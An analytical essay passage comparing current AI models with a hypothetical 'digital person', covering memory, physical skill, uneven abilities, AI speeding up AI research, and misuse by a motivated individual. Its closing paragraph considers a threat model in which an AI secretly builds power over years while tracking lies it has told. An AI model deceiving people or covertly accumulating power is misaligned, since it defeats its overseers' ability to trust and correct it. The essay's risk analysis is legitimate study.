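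A model can learn quickly during a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, describing a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently the model learns to handle new environments. OpenAI chose that comment to promote its product, but Kamradt's organisation specialises in such tests. It is harder for a model to keep what it has learnt, because each session normally starts afresh.

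Developers can let the model reread its old conversations, but there would be too many for it to reread them all. An employee who reads and hears 5,000 words an hour would take in ten million words, or about 13 million tokens, in 2,000 working hours. That is a hundred times as much text as the longest input in Epoch AI's estimates of how many copies the world's chips could run. The model would have to rely on notes, as a digital person restored from a backup would. A developer could also train the next version on what thousands of copies had learnt at work. This would be slower than the way a person learns, but every copy would receive all the new knowledge at once.

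Physical skill is a smaller problem for the comparison, since the digital person has no body either. METR's tasks, the physics problems and the mathematics can all be done on a computer. In OpenAI's protein work of November 2026, a company's laboratory made and tested the designs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The digital person would still remember having hands, so when instructing a technician they would know how a stuck lid feels just before it gives way, while a model has only descriptions to draw on.

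### How uneven abilities change the argument

A task requires only some of a person's abilities, so a system can be dangerous or useful long before it has all of them. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 needed to understand code and act quickly. They could do this without remembering what happened a month earlier or choosing a research topic, and despite their poor record at running shops. Vinge expected some future minds to be very human-like but so one-sided that they would have been put in a mental hospital in his day.

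AI research may be another such task, and perhaps the most important one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used to count copies, then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

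1. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to √(labour × computing power).
3. With the same computing power, doubling output requires 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it requires 3² = 9 times.
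4. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff estimate that they work about twelve times as fast with AI. By Amdahl's law, this would mean that at most a twelfth of their former work still takes as long as it used to. People could still be choosing every research direction, as long as this never took much of their time. A very large speed-up is therefore possible even if the models have weak judgement.

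The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret what they saw. Cotra calls her figure of ten very uncertain. Even if the true figure were three, AI would still be changing the pace of its own development while failing tests that a good research manager would pass.

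For this reason, it could be a mistake to wait for a system that matches a person in everything before taking the danger seriously. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and has found that they grow at similar rates. Suppose a model's horizon is 1,000 times longer in programming than in some other kind of work, and both double every 3.6 months. The weaker ability would take about three years to reach the stronger one's current level. By the time the model could do tasks in the other field that take a person a week, it could do programming tasks that take a person about 20 years.

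People can also supply what a system lacks. A patient person with a grudge but no scientific training could provide the motive and the long-term plan, while a model provided the expertise. Amodei's reassurance that anyone clever enough to cause a catastrophe probably has too much to lose doesn't apply in this case. Combining abilities in this way also helps a doctor who has a good idea for a drug but can't do the chemistry.

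Current models' uneven abilities make some of the frightening scenarios less likely for now. To build up power secretly over several years, a system would have to remember what lies it had told and to whom, and notice when a plan was no longer worth pursuing. The digital person could do both, but these tasks are close to what current models do worst.
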